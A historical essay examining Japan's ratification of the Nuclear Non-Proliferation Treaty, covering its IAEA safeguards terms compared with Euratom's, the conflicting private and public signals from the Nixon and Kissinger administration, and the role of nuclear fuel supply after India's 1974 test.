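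Japan took a risk by ratifying on the basis of a draft, because it could no longer withhold ratification if the IAEA changed its mind. The risk seems to have been modest, since the IAEA had already accepted similar terms for Euratom, and the text signed in 1977 matched what had been promised in 1973.

The agreement also left the strategic points and expected inspection effort for individual plants to "subsidiary arrangements", which Japan and the IAEA were to try to complete within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force, or by early March 1978. Until they agreed on the strategic points, IAEA inspectors checking Japan's initial declaration could go to any location where the declaration showed nuclear material. So when the Diet approved ratification, nobody could say exactly how many days of inspection a given Japanese plant would face.

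### Japan's Protocol and Euratom's

The promise of equality is in a Protocol attached to Japan's agreement, which JAEA also reproduces. Much of it copies Euratom's Protocol almost word for word, with the Japanese government in Euratom's place, but several of the small differences matter.

| Subject | Euratom, April 1973 | Japan, March 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | No such clause | Treatment "not less favourable" than that of other states or groups of states, if Japan's system is equally independent and effective (Article 2) |
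| Local inspections | The IAEA takes account of inspections under Euratom's "multinational system" (Article 11) | The IAEA takes account of the Japanese government's inspections (Article 10) |
| Rules for calculating inspection effort | Already applied to specific examples (Article 12) | Still to be set out (Article 11) |
| Conditions for the agreed maximum at each plant | Include Euratom carrying out its share of inspection (Article 13) | Include Japan carrying out its share and achieving its technical objective (Article 12) |
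| Routine inspections | At the same time as Euratom's; IAEA inspectors observe where that is enough (Article 14) | At the same time as Japan's; IAEA inspectors observe where that is enough (Article 13) |
| Ad hoc inspections, such as checks on the initial declaration | By observation where that is enough (Article 24) | By observation where that is enough (Article 17) |
| Samples | Normally taken together, from the same batches (Article 22) | No such clause |
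| Joint body | Liaison committee, meeting at least once a year (Article 25) | Joint committee, meeting periodically (Article 18) |

Under Article 2, Japan could claim any easier terms that the IAEA later gave Euratom or any other state or group of states. The article has no end date, and Euratom's Protocol has no such provision.

However, Japan qualifies for equal treatment only if its national system reaches and maintains the same independence and technical effectiveness as the systems Japan compares it with. The Protocol does not name anyone to judge this. In practice the IAEA would judge first, since it plans its own inspections. Japan could raise a disagreement in the joint committee. It could also go to arbitration, because the Protocol is part of the agreement, which provides for binding arbitration of most disputes.

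Technical effectiveness depends mainly on staff, instruments and laboratories, which Japan could train or buy, but independence was harder to achieve. Under the agreement, the IAEA must consider how far plant operators are functionally independent of the system that checks them. Fischer said Euratom deserved credit under this criterion to the extent that its inspectors could verify operators' accounts impartially. Euratom's inspectors answered to a body shared by several countries, while Japan's answered to a government that was promoting nuclear power. At Tokai, Japan's inspectors would also be checking another part of the state, because a public corporation was building the reprocessing plant.

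The condition in Article 12 is also stricter for Japan. For each plant, the two sides agree on an estimate of the IAEA's inspection effort, which normally serves as the maximum. In Europe, Euratom keeps that maximum in place partly by carrying out the inspections it has promised. Japan must also achieve the technical objective of its inspections. If it fails, the agreed maximum no longer applies and the IAEA can send more inspectors, up to the general ceiling for that type of plant.

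Euratom was also ahead of Japan in working out how to calculate inspection effort. By April 1973 it had worked through specific examples with the IAEA, and by the time Fischer wrote, the two had drawn up confidential documents for several plants. Japan accepted rules for calculating inspection effort that it still had to agree on with the IAEA. Article 2 gave Japan a strong argument for Euratom's rules, but only if its national system was good enough.

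### One inspection under both agreements

Take two factories that make fuel from low-enriched uranium, one in West Germany and one in Japan. Each handles 400 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium a year, so both have the ceiling of 244 man-days calculated above. Suppose that an inspection at the German factory involves samples from 50 containers:

1. The operator reports changes in its stock to Euratom, which checks the figures and sends monthly reports to the IAEA.
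2. Before the inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA how many items it will check, of what types and with what contents. The IAEA uses this to decide whether to attend.
3. At the factory, Euratom's inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books and count the containers. They choose 50 at random for sampling. The IAEA's inspectors watch, and take duplicates of ten of the samples.
4. The IAEA has its ten duplicates analysed and compares the results with Euratom's and the operator's. If all three agree, it has good grounds to trust the other 40 as well.
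5. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers. If the IAEA had stayed away, Euratom would have sent an inspection report instead.

Fischer described this as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. This reduces the IAEA's work because random duplicates test Euratom's methods as well as the operator's uranium. The method fails if anyone can predict which containers the inspectors will choose, or if the IAEA cannot check the measurements independently.

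At the Japanese factory, government inspectors do the job Euratom does in Western Europe, following nearly the same steps. They collect the operator's reports, tell the IAEA what they plan to check, and inspect alongside IAEA staff. The Protocol does not require joint sampling from the same batches, but the main agreement lets the IAEA observe sampling and obtain duplicate samples, so the two sides can arrange the same procedure.

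The two agreements differ when local inspectors turn up as planned but their measurements are too poor to support a conclusion. Under either agreement, the IAEA can do its own checks if they are urgent and essential to the inspection and it could not have foreseen the need for them. In Japan, failing to achieve the technical objective would also remove the agreed maximum for the factory. In Europe, poor measurements alone would not remove the maximum, although the IAEA could give less weight to Euratom's work in its later estimates.

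### The American and British offers

Japan had given up its demand for compulsory inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, but it still had the voluntary offers that the United States and Britain made in December 1967. President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. The offers answered a commercial complaint. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their secrets while their American competitors faced neither problem.

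Taking up the American and British offers in full would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive in international competition. Japan, Italy and West Germany supported this compromise. For Japan, this meant giving up equal coverage to hold down the cost and concentrate inspections on the plants most likely to compete with its own.

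In November 1972 the United States proposed terms to the IAEA for inspections of American facilities, but assumed that Japan and West Germany would undergo equivalent inspections under the NPT. Each side's inspections therefore depended partly on the other's, and Japan could not expect to see the American offer in operation before ratifying.

When Japan ratified the treaty, the American agreement had not yet gone to the IAEA's board. The board considered it in September 1976, the United States signed it in November 1977, and it took effect on 9 December 1980, four and a half years after Japan's ratification. Britain was also slower than Japan. In October 1979 the European Commission was still seeking approval for the detailed arrangements to carry out the British offer, in its *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979).

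The American agreement also left the United States much freer than Japan. The American government decided which plants were eligible, could withdraw a plant that became directly important to national security, and could move nuclear material to places that the IAEA did not inspect. Japan's agreement covered all its peaceful nuclear material. In early 1981 the IAEA chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full safeguards, less than 2 per cent of the more than 200 eligible American plants.

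This low figure somewhat understates what Japan gained. The IAEA changed its selection about every two years, and by the end of 1984 it had selected at least once every American factory that made fuel for commercial power reactors. Some of these selections required only record-keeping and reporting, without routine inspections. Still, American fuel manufacturers had to accept some of the same burden as their Japanese competitors.

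### How equal was Japan?

Japan never came close to equality with the nuclear powers. The American and British offers to accept inspections spread some of the commercial burden, but those inspections were voluntary and selective, while Japan had to accept comprehensive ones.

Japan's terms compare much more favourably with Western Europe's. Japan got the same basic method, the same preference for observing local inspectors and a right to any better treatment that others might receive. Judged by its text, the agreement met Japan's 1970 condition that safeguards should not put it at a substantial disadvantage. While in force, it also suspended the IAEA's older safeguards agreements in Japan, which largely met the request to replace inspections tied to particular suppliers.

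Nobody outside the IAEA and the governments involved could easily check whether Japanese plants received as much inspection as European ones. The inspection estimates for each plant were confidential. The fuel cycles also differed, and a country with more plutonium plants could expect more inspection even under identical rules.

Equal treatment also cost Japan money, because each side paid its own expenses under the agreement and Japan had to fund a national inspectorate to limit the IAEA's effort. Japan was still building parts of that system after the agreement took effect, and the Nuclear Material Control Center's sample-analysis laboratory at Tokai opened only in February 1979. Euratom's members also paid for their own inspectors, but they shared the cost and had started years earlier.

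Finally, the Protocol dealt only with inspections. It did not give Japan the freer hand in reprocessing that Euratom countries enjoyed with American fuel.

### Inspection in Japan today

Japan still combines national and international inspection. The government's safeguards office is now part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, according to JAEA. Since January 2000 the Nuclear Material Control Center has also carried out inspections for the government. National inspectors do essentially the same checks as IAEA inspectors. At the reprocessing plant in Rokkasho, in northern Japan, the two groups share a laboratory but draw their own conclusions. An Additional Protocol, in force since December 1999, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can also look for any undeclared nuclear material and activities.

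## Did Washington want Japan to ratify?

The State Department wanted Japan to ratify throughout, though it did not always push hard. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were in no hurry. In January 1972 Nixon privately told Prime Minister Sato that Japan might take its time, and Kissinger was still repeating that advice in February 1973. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, changed course after India's nuclear test in May 1974. In February 1975 the United States formally told Japan that it should ratify as soon as possible.

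Joseph Frankel wrote in 1977 that American attitudes were "consistently in favour of Japan's ratification". In *The Smiling Buddha effect*, the political scientist Joseph O'Mahoney calls that statement false, citing documents that were still classified when Frankel wrote. O'Mahoney is right that the White House was not consistently in favour, but American diplomats were, and Washington usually expressed their view in public.

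### From persuasion to restraint

President Johnson's administration, which negotiated the treaty, tried to win Japan over by consulting it. On 8 May 1967 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, met Foreign Minister Takeo Miki in Tokyo to go through the draft. Purnell (1967), an official at the American embassy, sent Foster a record of the talk.

Miki wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarmament, and doubted that other countries would join without such a commitment. Foster replied that there would be no treaty if the negotiators tried to include one. He offered a statement of intentions instead, and a review conference to check on progress. He also assured Miki that the United States could supply Japan's nuclear fuel. Foster mainly argued that every new nuclear power made the world more dangerous, and he made no exception for Japan. Miki was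 prime minister when Japan ratified the treaty nine years later.

Nixon, who took office in January 1969, had less interest in recruiting members. At a National Security Council meeting on 29 January, Kissinger asked how hard the United States should push other countries once it had ratified. Nixon wanted "no arm twisting", according to the minutes that O'Mahoney quotes. A week later, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, Kissinger (1969) instructed the government to make no effort to press other nations to follow, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany". Officials could sound optimistic that others would join, but had to dissociate themselves from any plan to pressure them. Nixon submitted the treaty to the Senate the same day, and the Senate approved it in March by 83 votes to 15.

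The order does not mention Japan, and the reasons for it had more to do with Europe. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* had given Vice President Spiro Agnew the arguments for and against the treaty. One objection was that the treaty had already harmed relations with West Germany, India and Israel, and that further American pressure might cause more trouble. Another was that it would limit future arrangements for regional defence, including a possible nuclear force shared with Asian allies.

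Nixon still wanted to influence other countries, however. Also on 5 February, Kissinger (1969) used *National Security Study Memorandum 13* to order a study, due within a month, of how the United States could influence key countries' decisions to sign or ratify. So in 1969 the policy was to avoid open pressure. Neither memorandum suggests that Nixon wanted an ally to stay out of the treaty.

### San Clemente, January 1972

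Nixon went further when Sato visited him in San Clemente, California, on 6 and 7 January 1972. Nixon was about to make his first trip to China, and the announcement of that trip had shocked Japan.

On the first day, Sato asked whether the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could persuade China and France to join the treaty. Nixon doubted it and asked whether Japan had signed. Sato said it had, but was waiting for a fair inspection system before ratifying, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972) on that meeting. Nixon also told Sato that Japan was "naked before the world" in its own defence. He thought Japan had to choose between building its own deterrent and accommodating its nuclear-armed neighbours, and that neither was acceptable. Sato answered that the Diet had adopted the three non-nuclear principles, so Japan had to rely on the American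 nuclear umbrella.

The next morning Sato asked directly whether Japan should "move rapidly to ratify" the treaty. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972) for 7 January, Nixon first answered in line with his 1969 order, saying that each nation should decide for itself and that the United States was not pressuring Japan. But he then added that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and asked Sato to forget that he had said it.

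Sato asked Nobuhiko Ushiba, his ambassador in Washington, whether inspection was the only thing holding up ratification, and Ushiba said it was. O'Mahoney attributes this answer to Sato, who had told Nixon much the same thing the day before.

Nixon agreed that inspection was important, but returned to his own point. He thought Japan's position would be stronger if its possible opponents "were given cause to worry". He understood that the Japanese government had to promise its public not to develop its military power, but thought it would do better in foreign policy not to specify what it would not do. He recalled President Eisenhower's advice that an enemy who knows what you will not do will push you around.

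Sato did not take up the suggestion. He spoke of the deep anti-war feeling in Japan, said all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons, and described his visit to the museum in Hiroshima. Nixon replied with a hunting story about how "a sitting duck could easily become a Peking duck".

O'Mahoney thinks this exchange can only mean that Nixon wanted China to believe Japan might build nuclear weapons, and that ratification would have removed that doubt. This is surely the natural reading, but Nixon did not tell Sato to reject the treaty or to build a bomb. He may not even have had a policy on the subject before they spoke, since he had to ask the day before whether Japan had signed. His remark became policy when Kissinger began repeating it.

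### Two messages to Tokyo

By the spring of 1972 the State Department worried that Japan doubted American support for the treaty. Nixon had left the treaty out of his annual foreign policy report, and some people in Tokyo concluded that his administration was losing interest in non-proliferation, particularly where Japan was concerned. The department wanted Nixon to endorse the treaty again at a ceremony in April, and Kissinger's staff put a general statement into his draft remarks.

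The week before Kissinger was due to visit Japan in June, U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary of state for political affairs, asked him to tell the Japanese that the United States still wanted them to ratify. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson reported "recurring indications of uncertainty" in Japan about how firmly Washington opposed a Japanese bomb. A senior Soviet official at the IAEA had also raised the matter. Johnson wanted a high-ranking official to settle these doubts "once and for all".

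He also argued that Japanese membership would help the United States. He believed that both Moscow and Beijing would welcome it and that it might encourage other countries close to being able to build a bomb to join. The timing was good because the superpowers had just agreed to limit their strategic weapons, which weakened the complaint that the treaty put all the burden on countries without nuclear weapons. Johnson suggested that Kissinger reaffirm the Security Treaty at the same time, because Japan's decision would depend partly on its confidence in the nuclear umbrella.

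Johnson expected Beijing to be pleased if Japan renounced nuclear weapons, whereas Nixon wanted to keep Beijing guessing about whether Japan would build them. Johnson may not have known what Nixon had said, because Kissinger had approved the San Clemente records but allowed no further distribution.

Kissinger did not do as Johnson asked. Back in Washington on 13 June, he complained to Nixon that the State Department had been "bugging the daylights out of me" to support the treaty publicly in Japan. When the American ambassador was present, he had "sort of mumbled around", but he had privately told Sato and the foreign minister, Takeo Fukuda, that what Nixon had said at San Clemente was American policy.

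Sato left office the following month, but stayed in touch with both men. On 31 January 1973 he visited Nixon at the White House. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) does not mention the treaty, but it records Nixon repeating his general view that "to say we won't do this or that encourages aggression".

In Tokyo that February, Kissinger asked Sato whether he remembered their discussion of the treaty at San Clemente. Sato said he remembered it in detail and often thought of it. Kissinger assured him that the policy had not changed and advised him to ignore what anyone else might say. O'Mahoney thinks Kissinger probably meant the State Department. For over a year, then, a Japanese politician who asked what Washington thought could have got opposite answers from the embassy and from Kissinger.

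### A promise left out

The diplomats tried again in the summer of 1973, when Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka came to Washington. The American side proposed a clause for his joint statement with Nixon in which Tanaka told Nixon that Japan would contribute to disarmament by ratifying the treaty.

Japan refused to include the clause in the joint statement. According to a Japanese document of 13 August 1973 that The Japan Times describes, Japanese officials explained that LDP members of the Diet disagreed about the treaty. They said the clause would make Japan seem to have given in to American pressure, which would make early ratification harder. The Americans accepted the argument, and the two leaders left the clause out of their 1 August statement.

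The White House's role in the proposal is unclear. On 30 July a member of Kissinger's staff asked him for guidance on the draft statement, and he approved the recommendations on the day the statement came out, according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–12*. The entry does not indicate whether those recommendations dealt with the treaty. The clause contradicted what Kissinger had told Sato in February, so it probably came from officials following the State Department's position.

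The Japanese objection was partly an excuse but also a reasonable point about tactics. A public promise would have let opponents in the LDP present the treaty as an American demand. Supporters needed a quieter signal that Washington wanted Japan to ratify, because opponents had started to claim it did not.

### "The United States did not want Japan to ratify"

In March 1974 a Japanese diplomat, Toshio Yamazaki, told American officials that cabinet ministers who opposed the treaty were arguing that the United States had lost its enthusiasm for it.

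Masahiro Nishibori, Japan's disarmament ambassador, was more specific in September. He had heard reports that Nixon had told Sato "quite directly" that Japan would do better not to ratify and to keep the option of nuclear weapons. Washington had never explicitly denied these reports. Nishibori said that the treaty's few opponents in the governing party now relied largely on the allegation that the United States did not want Japan to ratify.

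Nishibori also suggested that President Ford use his November visit to Tokyo to tell Prime Minister Tanaka, "even in a low-key way", that he hoped Japan would ratify. Nishibori believed this would be the final factor in persuading Tanaka to proceed.

Nishibori wanted Japan to ratify, so he had a reason to exaggerate the problem and make the solution sound easy. But in February 1975 the American embassy also reported a growing feeling in Tokyo that the United States no longer really cared whether Japan ratified. Two senior State Department officials, Philip Habib and Winston Lord, warned Kissinger that Yasuhiro Nakasone was "misrepresenting" Kissinger's past comments to show that Washington had no special interest in the matter. O'Mahoney calls Nakasone the trade minister, but the Wilson Center's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975) shows that he was the LDP's secretary-general by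 that April.

Nakasone may not have been misrepresenting anything. If he had heard what Kissinger told Sato and Fukuda in 1972, his account was close to the truth, though out of date. Habib and Lord may not have known about Kissinger's remarks.

### Kissinger changes course

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Five days later Kissinger ordered a review of American policy on the treaty, including whether the United States should press countries that had not yet joined. Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, told colleagues in June that Washington had once taken the lead in seeking members for the treaty but had "relaxed on this in a fashion which frankly I have not liked".

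Kissinger himself took some persuading. At a staff meeting on 12 July, Lord, then the department's head of policy planning, argued that even an imperfect effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would gain time. A Japanese bomb would be much more serious than an Argentine one, he added, so it was worth trying to keep the number of nuclear states down. Fred Iklé, then director of the arms control agency, thought the United States could gain ten to fifteen years.

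Kissinger was willing to suppose that nuclear weapons would probably spread inevitably and that the United States should still try to slow the process. But he would not let non-proliferation "ride every aspect of our policy", according to the transcript in the National Security Archive's *The Secretary's Analytic Staff Meeting* (1974). He was particularly wary of joint guarantees with the Soviet Union for countries without nuclear weapons. Such guarantees would alarm China and Europe, and he doubted that Japan would want to rely on a Soviet promise. Some countries might even prefer to have their own bomb.

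Lord and Iklé came back with a fuller strategy, which named Japan and Italy as countries that might delay ratification or decide against it. When the group met again on 8 August, Kissinger asked why the treaty mattered so much. Lord called it central to the whole effort because it was the main worldwide tool the United States already had. Iklé added that a government that had ratified would find it harder to decide at home to build a bomb. Kissinger then asked whether anything Washington did could make other countries ratify. Iklé suggested concentrating on "Japan and Italy, where they are close to a decision". One way to encourage ratification was to suggest that members would have better access to nuclear supplies.

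O'Mahoney attributes Kissinger's change of policy to the Indian test, and the timing supports him. The review began within days, and Kissinger said the explosion had prompted it. But the test's effect is hard to separate from that of Nixon's resignation, which he announced on the evening of 8 August, hours after the second meeting. The review had started in Nixon's name, so his departure cannot explain why it began. It may have made the next step easier, since Ford could tell Japan that he wanted ratification without contradicting himself.

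In his briefing notes for Ford's trip to Tokyo in November 1974, Kissinger advised him against applying heavy pressure. Ford was to say that the United States was glad to note "Japan's announced intention to ratify the Treaty". This was close to what Nishibori had asked for, but Tanaka resigned within weeks of the visit, and three months later the embassy was still reporting doubts about what Washington wanted.

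Sato, meanwhile, had publicly backed ratification. He won the Nobel Peace Prize that year and discussed his speech with Kissinger in Tokyo during Ford's visit. He wanted to propose that the five nuclear powers renounce the first use of nuclear weapons. Kissinger objected that this would put Japan in great danger, because the Soviet Union and China had far larger armies than their neighbours. Sato left the proposal out. His speech in Oslo on 11 December still urged Japan to ratify the treaty, according to a White House summary in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1975). The following month Kissinger sent him a warm letter of praise.

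Washington made its position clear on 24 February 1975, four days after Habib and Lord had warned Kissinger about Nakasone. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the Japanese ambassador, Takeshi Yasukawa, on Kissinger's behalf that Japan should ratify as soon as possible. Ingersoll had been ambassador in Tokyo in June 1972, when Kissinger was vague about the treaty in public and gave Sato the opposite advice in private.

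Kissinger later gave Foreign Minister Miyazawa a renewed pledge to defend Japan. In September 1975 he told the Japanese government that ratification would "simplify a number of other matters", including American exports of nuclear materials and equipment. Miki, who had succeeded Tanaka as prime minister, personally assured Ford that he would go ahead with ratification.

### How far the records go

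Almost everything known about the private advice to Sato comes from the American side. James Wickel, an interpreter from the American embassy in Tokyo, drafted the San Clemente memoranda, which summarise the conversation rather than transcribe it. The evidence for June 1972 is weaker still, because it is Kissinger's own account to Nixon, who would have been pleased to hear that his adviser had ignored the State Department. Ingersoll reported afterwards that some Japanese officials were annoyed at how hard it was to keep track of Kissinger's statements on that trip, according to a note in the US State Department's *November 1971–December 1972*.

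It is also unclear who in Tokyo knew of Nixon's remark. Ushiba and a Japanese interpreter heard it, and Kissinger said he told Fukuda. O'Mahoney thinks the news spread quickly among Japan's top policymakers, which is plausible, but the earliest complaint he cites dates from March 1974, more than two years after San Clemente. Nixon had said that Japan might take its time, but in Nishibori's later version he said that it would be better not to ratify at all. Somebody may have embellished the remark, or Nixon or Kissinger may have put it more bluntly on another occasion.

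Nixon's advice probably did not delay ratification much while he was president. Japan had said since 1970 that it would not ratify without equal inspections, and it did not settle the draft of its agreement with the IAEA until 1975. The advice could do more damage after that, when inspection was no longer the main obstacle and opponents in the LDP needed other arguments. By then Washington had formally told Japan that it wanted ratification, but the Diet did not approve the treaty until May 1976.

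## How did nuclear fuel supply weigh on the decision?

The need for fuel was the most practical argument for ratification. Japan bought nearly all its enriched uranium from the United States, and since 1971 the contracts had let Washington end supply if it conflicted with American duties under the NPT. No supplier cut Japan off before it ratified, and Washington could probably have kept selling to Japan lawfully even if Japan had stayed outside the treaty. But suppliers tightened their export rules after India's nuclear test in May 1974, and by early 1976 people in the Japanese nuclear industry were convinced that their future fuel supply depended on ratification.

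### A dependence that was about to grow

The oil crisis that began in October 1973 made nuclear power the main alternative to oil in Japanese energy policy. In its long-term plan of September 1978, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission reported that Japan had 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that March. The commission adopted targets of 33 gigawatts for fiscal year 1985 and 60 for 1990.

Those targets were set after ratification and were lower than earlier forecasts. The government had reduced its target for 1985 to 33 gigawatts in June 1977, according to ATOMICA (1998), and the commission admitted that Japan could no longer reach the forecasts in its 1972 plan. Local opposition to new plants was the main obstacle. Officials who debated ratification in 1974 and 1975 therefore probably expected to need more fuel than these figures imply.

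At the time, though, reactors were a small part of Japan's power supply. The 8 gigawatts made up little more than 7 per cent of its generating capacity in 1978. In 1977, cracked pipes and damaged steam generators held the reactors to a record low of 42 per cent of their potential output. If the United States had stopped selling fuel in 1976, Japan would have lost a modest share of its electricity. A power company deciding whether to order a reactor had more to fear, because the plant would take years to build and then need enriched uranium for decades.

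Japan could not expect to enrich its own fuel soon. In 1978 the commission still described the country as wholly dependent on foreign enrichment and did not expect a commercial plant in Japan until about 1990. Uranium is easy to store, so a stockpile would have reduced the effect of an interruption in supply, but that year the commission was still studying how to create one.

Natural uranium was less of a worry because more countries sold it. Canada supplied some, but most Japanese reactors needed it enriched, which in the early 1970s meant sending it to an American plant. Japan's agreement with Canada, in force since July 1960, covered only uranium shipped directly between the two countries. A revision that took effect in 1980 extended it to uranium enriched in a third country on the way, according to JAEA's handbook. Until then, Canada had less legal control over Japan's fuel than the United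 States did.

### The 1971 contract clause

The US Atomic Energy Commission sold uranium enrichment to foreign power companies under long-term contracts. From 1971 these contracts allowed the American government to terminate them unilaterally if they conflicted with its NPT obligations. A side letter confirmed this for the Japanese customers. Both facts come from a table in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974).

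The obligation came from Article III.2, which required safeguards on nuclear exports and bound the United States whether or not Japan joined the treaty. If a Japanese company's fuel no longer met this requirement, the United States would have to stop deliveries. The clause let it do so without breaking its contract with the company.

Article III.2 of the treaty requires safeguards on exported nuclear material, which is narrower than a right to cut off any country that failed to ratify. American fuel in Japan had been under IAEA inspection since the 1960s. On the ordinary reading, Washington could keep supplying it for as long as those inspections continued, even if Japan did not ratify.

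Japan was at risk because the United States would interpret its own treaty obligations. Washington might one day decide that Article III.2 required inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material, as the treaty requires of its non-nuclear-weapon members. Japan would then have fallen short, though only by the small amount of material that the IAEA did not yet inspect. The contract gave a Japanese power company little protection if Washington changed its interpretation, and neither the company nor its government had another large supplier.

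### What India's test did in Japan

India had made its device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In Japan, the test at first helped the treaty's opponents. Within days, Japanese defence and nuclear experts predicted that it would make the country more reluctant to ratify, according to an American press summary quoted in O'Mahoney's *The Smiling Buddha effect*.

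Yoshiro Kawashima, the director of the Nuclear Material Control Center, described a "quantum change" that summer. He said that two months earlier no Japanese politician or official would have argued openly for keeping the nuclear option, but that such talk was now common on the right of the LDP. In June Prime Minister Tanaka said publicly that whether to go ahead with ratification was "under serious reconsideration".

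Opponents could argue that the treaty was failing. India, which had never joined, had now shown that a country could use imported civilian technology to build a nuclear explosive. If other states followed, Japan would have given up its own nuclear option for very little. The American embassy reported that even the Foreign Ministry was now questioning whether to proceed with ratification.

Others in Japan concluded instead that the chance to stop the spread of nuclear weapons might disappear for good if the climate did not improve. Disarmament Ambassador Nishibori told an American official in early 1975 that if Japan did not ratify now, it never would. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, which had worried in 1970 that inspections would handicap Japanese companies, called for early ratification on 21 February 1975. It noted that 82 states had already joined and argued that, after the previous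 year's explosion, as many potential nuclear powers as possible should ratify at once.

Most of the reports Washington received in the summer of 1974 came from Japanese who wanted the treaty to succeed. Kawashima ran an organisation that Japan had set up to prepare for membership, so he had reason to sound alarmed. Tanaka's public remark is better evidence that the test had shaken the government's plans.

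The test at first weakened the case for ratification in Tokyo, then strengthened it over the following year as foreign suppliers changed their terms. It led Kissinger to review American policy, and Canada began a thorough review of its nuclear exports and announced much stricter safeguards in December 1974.

### Reactors for Egypt and Israel

The stricter terms came too late to help supporters of the treaty in the summer of 1974. The United States had begun talks before the Indian test on supplying nuclear reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the NPT. It announced the agreements in June, a few weeks after the test.

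The announcement damaged the supporters' main argument. U. Alexis Johnson, by then a former ambassador to Japan, told Kissinger's staff meeting on 8 August that, according to his private contacts, Japanese supporters of ratification had mostly been arguing that without it Japan would in time risk losing the United States as a source of commercial fuel. But Washington was now offering whole reactors to two countries that were outside the treaty and had fought a war the previous October, so it seemed unlikely to refuse fuel to its most important ally in Asia.

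According to Kawashima, critics of the treaty, including Kinji Moriyama, the head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, immediately argued that the two deals proved Japan did not need the NPT to get nuclear fuel. In July the Foreign Ministry told the American embassy that the reactor offers and India's test had both strengthened the treaty's opponents.

Members of Congress soon criticised the offers. The administration had at first asked for safeguards only on the reactors it supplied, but by October 1974 it was demanding inspection of every nuclear facility in both countries. This made the terms at least as strict as those for NPT members. Israel backed away, perhaps because it did not want inspectors at Dimona, where it had the reactor behind its nuclear weapons programme. The deal with Egypt also stalled, and the United States signed no agreement until 5 August 1976, two months after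 Japan had ratified.

In July 1975 the embassy in Tokyo thought that American efforts to tighten controls had largely removed the Japanese doubts. The new terms also weakened the case for staying outside the treaty, since a country that had to open all its facilities to get American reactors would avoid few inspections by refusing to join. An opponent of ratification could still answer that Japan might accept such inspections without joining, and so keep its legal right to build a bomb.

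### The August 1974 table

The United Nations Bureau of the Japanese Foreign Ministry dated its table of arguments 30 August 1974, in the middle of this dispute. It set out the points for and against ratification with the bureau's notes beside them, and in several places named the people who held each view. The main entries, arranged here by subject, were:

| Subject | For ratification | Against ratification | The bureau's note |
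|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's image | It would end suspicions of nuclear armament and establish Japan as a peaceful nation. | It would perpetuate Japan's subordination to the United States (mainly the Communist Party). | None on this point |
| Nuclear option | Nuclear armament is difficult and unwise, so the freedom to choose it is an illusion. | Japan would lose that freedom. | Japan could withdraw at three months' notice. |
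| Foreign cooperation | Japan needs more of it and must make its position clear to get it (nuclear industry). | None on this point | The United States favours members when it gives nuclear assistance through the IAEA. |
| Inspections | The new system is simpler and will protect industrial secrets better. | It would leak secrets and hinder industry (Professor Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and others). | The IAEA already inspects almost all Japan's nuclear material. |
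| Fuel | Membership would help to secure a stable supply (nuclear industry). | Japan need not worry about fuel even outside the treaty (Nozawa and others). | American enrichment contracts contain the termination clause. |

The layout gives both sides equal space, but the notes mostly support ratification. To the claim that fuel supplies would continue, the bureau replied by citing the contract clause. It answered the fear of losing the nuclear option by citing the right to withdraw.

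The note on existing inspections supports arguments on both sides. It is reassuring for companies, because membership would expose them to little that was new. It also supports Nozawa's view of fuel, because the treaty gave the United States no reason to stop supplying material that the IAEA was already inspecting. The table omits this point and the reactor offers to Egypt and Israel, although Japanese diplomats had complained about those offers to the embassy only the month before.

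The bureau did not mention any threat either. The contract clause gave Washington a right that it might never use. Industry claimed only that belonging to the treaty would be advantageous if Japan wanted a stable fuel supply. The table does not show how likely an interruption was.

### The January 1975 case for ratification

Five months later the ministry wrote a longer paper, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation. According to a note at the top, readers may use the content for any purpose but should not quote the source. The officials evidently wrote the paper to give arguments to people who would have to persuade doubters, so it is a weaker guide than the August table to how strong the officials thought the other side was.

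The officials concluded that Japan should join the treaty to remove a cause of instability in its fuel supply. They cited its growing need for nuclear power, its dependence on American enrichment and the termination clause. But the clause was tied to safeguards, and the officials mentioned in the next paragraph that nearly all Japan's nuclear material was already under safeguards. They used this fact only to show that treaty inspections would not disturb industry, and did not consider whether it also made a suspension of supply less likely.

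The argument about technology is stronger. The officials expected Japan to seek cooperation in advanced fields that could also have military uses, and thought this would be difficult unless Japan clarified its position on nuclear weapons by ratifying. Enrichment is one example. A supplier already under contract to deliver fuel needed a reason to stop, but a government that had not promised to share technology could simply decline. IAEA inspections of existing fuel would not settle doubts about what Japan might do with a new technique.

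The paper also cites American and Soviet statements that treaty members would receive preference in the technical assistance the two countries gave through the IAEA. Such assistance went largely to developing countries, so the statements probably mattered to Japan mainly as a sign of how the suppliers were thinking.

The third main reason to ratify was Japan's image. The officials warned that if Japan kept hesitating now that it had a prospect of equal inspections, it would attract distrust and weaken the treaty. They said membership would confirm its position as a peaceful country. Image and supply were connected, because a government that suspected Japan of wanting a bomb would have good reason to withhold sensitive technology.

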